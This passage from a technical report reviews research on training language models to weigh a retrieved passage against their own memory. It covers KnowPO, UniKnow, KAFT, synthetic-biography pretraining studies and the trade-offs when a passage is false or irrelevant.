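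Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KnowPO*, add pairs for two other mistakes. Their example asks for the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US presidential election, when the model remembers Joe Biden:

| Passage | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Biden withdraws, Kamala Harris becomes the presumed nominee, and others compete to be her running mate | Kamala Harris | Joe Biden (remembered) |
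| The same | Kamala Harris | Mark Kelly (a possible running mate) |
| The 1968 election | Joe Biden | Hubert Humphrey (the 1968 nominee) |

The preferred answer for the 1968 passage is out of date. This pair is meant to make the model answer from memory when the passage doesn't help, whether or not its memory is right.

The researchers built the data from SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that their passages can't answer. Each prompt had four documents in random order. In a conflict, one document supported an answer that differed from the model's own, one was on the same topic, and two were on other topics. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on the correct responses and then applied DPO. The table shows how often the models gave the context's answer in a conflict, and how often they kept their closed-book answer when all four documents were irrelevant:

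| Training | Baichuan2-7B: conflict | Irrelevant | Llama-2-13B: conflict | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 9.8% | 52.7% | 12.0% |
| KAFT | 58.8% | 21.4% | 65.7% | 34.3% |
| KnowPO, fine-tuning only | 71.1% | 36.5% | 76.0% | 42.9% |
| KnowPO, DPO only | 69.4% | 37.5% | 74.7% | 42.9% |
| KnowPO, both | 80.6% | 38.8% | 76.1% | 44.6% |

The paper's headline improvement of over 37% is the relative rise from 58.8% to 80.6% for Baichuan2. Adding DPO to fine-tuning raised that model's score on conflicts by 9.5 points but added almost nothing for Llama 2. Even without any rejected answers, fine-tuning on the KnowPO data beat KAFT, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the choice of training contexts.

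DPO can also teach an unintended preference. At first, the responses based on memory tended to be longer than those based on the passage, and the models learned to favour length. Without a correction for this, Baichuan2 followed only 54.5% of conflicting contexts. Adding more pairs that rejected the remembered answer made the model follow conflicting documents more often, but also made irrelevant documents more distracting. The researchers settled on equal numbers of these pairs and the opposing kind.

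The models memorised few of the false answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked the training questions again without documents, 4.7% of Baichuan2's answers and 4.3% of Llama 2's matched the conflicting answers from training. The skill also carried over to medical questions, where Baichuan2 followed 96.2% of conflicting contexts, up from 58.7%, although those contexts were easier.

### Training a model to abstain

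Sometimes the passage is irrelevant and the model doesn't know the answer either. KAFT and KnowPO still train the model to answer from memory in this case, while *UniKnow* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains it to output "unknown".

The researchers ask a model each question ten times without a passage to find out what it knows. The model counts as knowing the answer if at least seven responses are correct, and as not knowing it if none are. Questions with one to six correct responses are left out. The researchers pair each remaining question with four passages: the original, a copy with a substituted answer, a random passage, and a highly ranked search result that lacks the answer. The target is the passage's answer if it has one, the remembered answer if the passage has none but the model knows it, and "unknown" otherwise. The training set has 4,000 examples, built from 1,000 questions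 from Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

The researchers compared this with KAFT and with the mixed-passage training of Yoran and colleagues, which uses relevant and irrelevant passages but no counterfactual ones. These are the exact-match scores for Llama 3 8B, averaged over seven datasets:

| Training | Passage contradicts memory | Only the passage helps | Only memory helps | Neither helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
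| None | 59.1 | 66.2 | 85.2 | 6.7 |
| Mixed passages | 36.3 | 61.3 | 90.8 | 14.0 |
| KAFT | 85.6 | 76.6 | 87.9 | 12.5 |
| UniKnow | 87.8 | 77.4 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

Yoran and colleagues left open whether training a model to ignore distractors also makes it reject surprising facts. The mixed-passage row helps answer this. After training, the share of conflicting passages that the model followed fell by 23 percentage points. The share fell for every model in the study except Llama 2 13B, seven of eight in all. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained models had two worked examples in their prompts and the trained ones had none. The mixed training also included passages that agreed with what the model knew, and these alone can reduce reliance on context.

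Adding counterfactual passages more than reversed the fall. Kim and colleagues changed KAFT so that the target for an irrelevant passage was always the true answer, even when the model didn't know it. This added the examples that the original KAFT was designed to avoid, but the model still followed 85.6% of conflicting passages. Developers can apparently train a model both to resist distractors and to accept new facts.

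When the answer could come only from memory, the UniKnow model scored 18 points below the untrained one, mainly because it had learned to abstain and declined questions it could have answered. Changing the share of "unknown" examples shifted the balance between wrong answers and unnecessary refusals, and the 25% used in the main experiment gave the best compromise. The variety of passages also affected how often the model abstained. On TriviaQA, replacing the counterfactual passages with ordinary ones cut the share of questions it declined from 18.5% to 3.5%, although the number of "unknown" examples should not have changed.

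### Documents that repeat and contradict themselves

All these methods correct a model that has already learned to use both its context and its memory. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Minsung Kim and colleagues studied how a model acquires that ability. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and field of study. Because they wrote all the text, they could change one property at a time.

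The researchers ran three tests throughout training. The first tested recall of facts about people in the training data, with no context. The second gave the model paragraphs about people it had never seen and tested it on one of them. The third, the conflict test, gave it a paragraph about a person from the training data with the facts altered.

The model did not learn to use its context unless its training documents repeated information. When each document had only one paragraph per person, the model could predict the facts only from memory, so it learned only recall. When each document instead had two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in random order, the model still needed memory for the first mention of a fact but could copy the second mention from the first. It learned to use the context before it learned to recall, probably because the same copying procedure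 works for everyone, while recall requires learning each person's facts.

In conflicts, however, this model consistently followed the context, even though it gave the correct facts a probability of 0.998 when it had no context.

The researchers then replaced each fact in the first paragraph about a person with a random alternative 1%, 5% or 10% of the time, and left the later paragraph unchanged. Even at 1%, the model came to rely more on its memory than on the context as training went on.

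A rough calculation shows why so few errors are enough. Suppose the model predicts the second mention of a birth city, chosen from 200 cities, by copying the first. The copy is right 99% of the time, so the best it can do is to give the copied city a probability of 0.99 and share the remaining 0.01 among the other 199. Its average loss is then

$$-0.99\log 0.99-0.01\log\frac{0.01}{199}\approx 0.11$$

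Recall has a lower loss than copying once it gives the correct city a probability above about 0.90. Early in training, recall is far below that threshold, so copying has the lower loss. By the end of training, recall's loss is close to zero.

But the model then came to rely too much on memory and began to lose its ability to use facts in the prompt. By the end of training with 1% errors, it answered only 31.5% of questions about unfamiliar people correctly, even though the prompt contained the answers. Its attention had moved from the facts in the context to the person's name, which helps it recall people it saw in training but doesn't help with people it has never seen.

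The researchers addressed this by making some people much more common than others, as in real text. They used a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the person at rank $r$ is proportional to $1/r$. By this formula, the most common 5% of people account for about 74% of mentions and the rarest 5% for less than 0.5%. The model never learned the rare people well, so it kept needing the context. Its accuracy on unfamiliar people rose to 84.0% with 1% errors, and from 14.1% to 57.4% with 10% errors.

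| Training documents | Behaviour in a conflict |
|---|---|
| No repetition | Follows memory |
| Repetition | Follows the context |
| Repetition and 1% errors | Follows the context early in training, then memory |
| Repetition and uneven frequencies | Mostly follows the context, however sure it is |
| All three | Follows memory for common people and the context for rare ones |

Only the last combination produced a model that read well, recalled well and chose between reading and recall according to how confident it was. The researchers conclude that the three properties must occur together. This holds for their small model, but even there the result was sensitive to the training data. With 100,000 people instead of 50,000, or with much more uneven frequencies, the model did not learn to recall facts reliably. With nearly even frequencies, it gradually lost its ability to read. Other properties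 of real text might have the same effect.

Developers often remove repeated text and balance their data before pretraining. The findings imply that doing so too aggressively could weaken a model's ability to use its context.

### Checks on real models

To see whether the same sequence occurs in real pretraining, the researchers tested Pythia models at different points in training on the capitals of real countries and of 100 invented ones. Pythia-6.9B learned to use its context before it learned to recall capitals. When context and memory conflicted, it favoured context at first and memory later, but it still used context well for the invented countries. Pythia models of other sizes also shifted towards memory, the larger ones most, and OLMo-7B developed similarly.

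This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that repetition, errors and uneven frequencies were the cause, because nobody varied them in the Pythia or OLMo data.

Instruction tuning on TULU then reversed the preference. Pythia-6.9B gave the context's answer in 5.3% of conflicts before tuning and 77.7% after, and OLMo-7B's rate rose from 38.9% to 71.6%. Measuring only before and after tuning could miss a peak like the one Goyal and colleagues found. In *Rewired or Gated?*, tuning had the opposite effect for terse claims.

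A more controlled test used the invented biographies again, with 500 steps of further training on only 1,000 people. A model pretrained with 1% errors relied less on memory after training on error-free documents. A model pretrained without errors began to rely on memory after training on documents that contained them, especially for the facts it was most confident about, and more errors made this effect stronger. Developers may therefore be able to increase or decrease a model's reliance on memory after pretraining, with fairly little data.

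### Irrelevant and false passages

Counterfactual training rewards a model for repeating false statements from a passage, but the evidence mostly suggests that it doesn't make models more likely to follow irrelevant passages. In tests by Kim and colleagues, KAFT made Llama 3 8B much more likely to follow a conflicting passage and also slightly better at answering from memory when the passage was irrelevant. Six of the eight models tested improved at answering from memory in this way, and the other two lost less than 3 points. KnowPO also improved both abilities, although its models still abandoned their own answers more than half the time when the documents were irrelevant. Both methods include irrelevant passages in training, so these results don't show the effect of counterfactual passages alone.

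However, pushing a model away from its memory can make it take the wrong answer from a relevant passage. In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested a method that adjusts a model's output probabilities to favour the context. On MuSiQue questions with conflicts, it cut errors caused by sticking to memory from 13.6% to 7.3%, but raised errors caused by misreading the context from 5.2% to 14.3%, so total errors increased. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so training may not have the same effect. KnowPO's pair that rejects Mark Kelly is aimed directly at this kind of misreading.

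The objection is much stronger for relevant but false passages. UniKnow treats every passage as accurate and uses the altered ones to represent new information. But a language model generated the substituted answers, so the 87.8% score on conflicts is also the rate at which Llama 3 gave false answers to questions it could otherwise answer correctly. The same applies to KnowPO's counterfactual documents. Neither method trains the model to distinguish an update from a falsehood, because the target answer follows the passage in both cases.

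The extra reliance on context is worthwhile if the passage is right more often than the model when the two disagree. UniKnow training made Llama 3 follow about 29 more of every 100 conflicting passages. If the passage is right in 60% of conflicts and the model in the other 40%, those 29 changes would correct about 17 answers and introduce about 12 errors. If the percentages are swapped, they would correct about 12 answers and introduce about 17 errors.

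Counterfactual training may also remove some protection that models already have. Longpre and colleagues suggested that T5's resistance to some nonsensical substitutes, such as a name in place of a date, could partly protect a system against planted misinformation. They did not test for this resistance again after counterfactual training, but a model that almost never gives its remembered answer is unlikely to have kept much of it.

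The biography experiments offer a partial solution. The model trained on error-free repetition accepted nearly any paragraph, and a few contradictions taught it not to. But Minsung Kim and colleagues used random errors, which gave the model no training in judging whether a passage was credible. It learned to rely on its memory when its confidence was high. A model that follows this rule would reject many falsehoods about well-known facts, but it could also reject AFP's report from Equatorial Guinea if it had high confidence that the capital was Malabo. It would still accept a false claim about a town that its training had barely covered.
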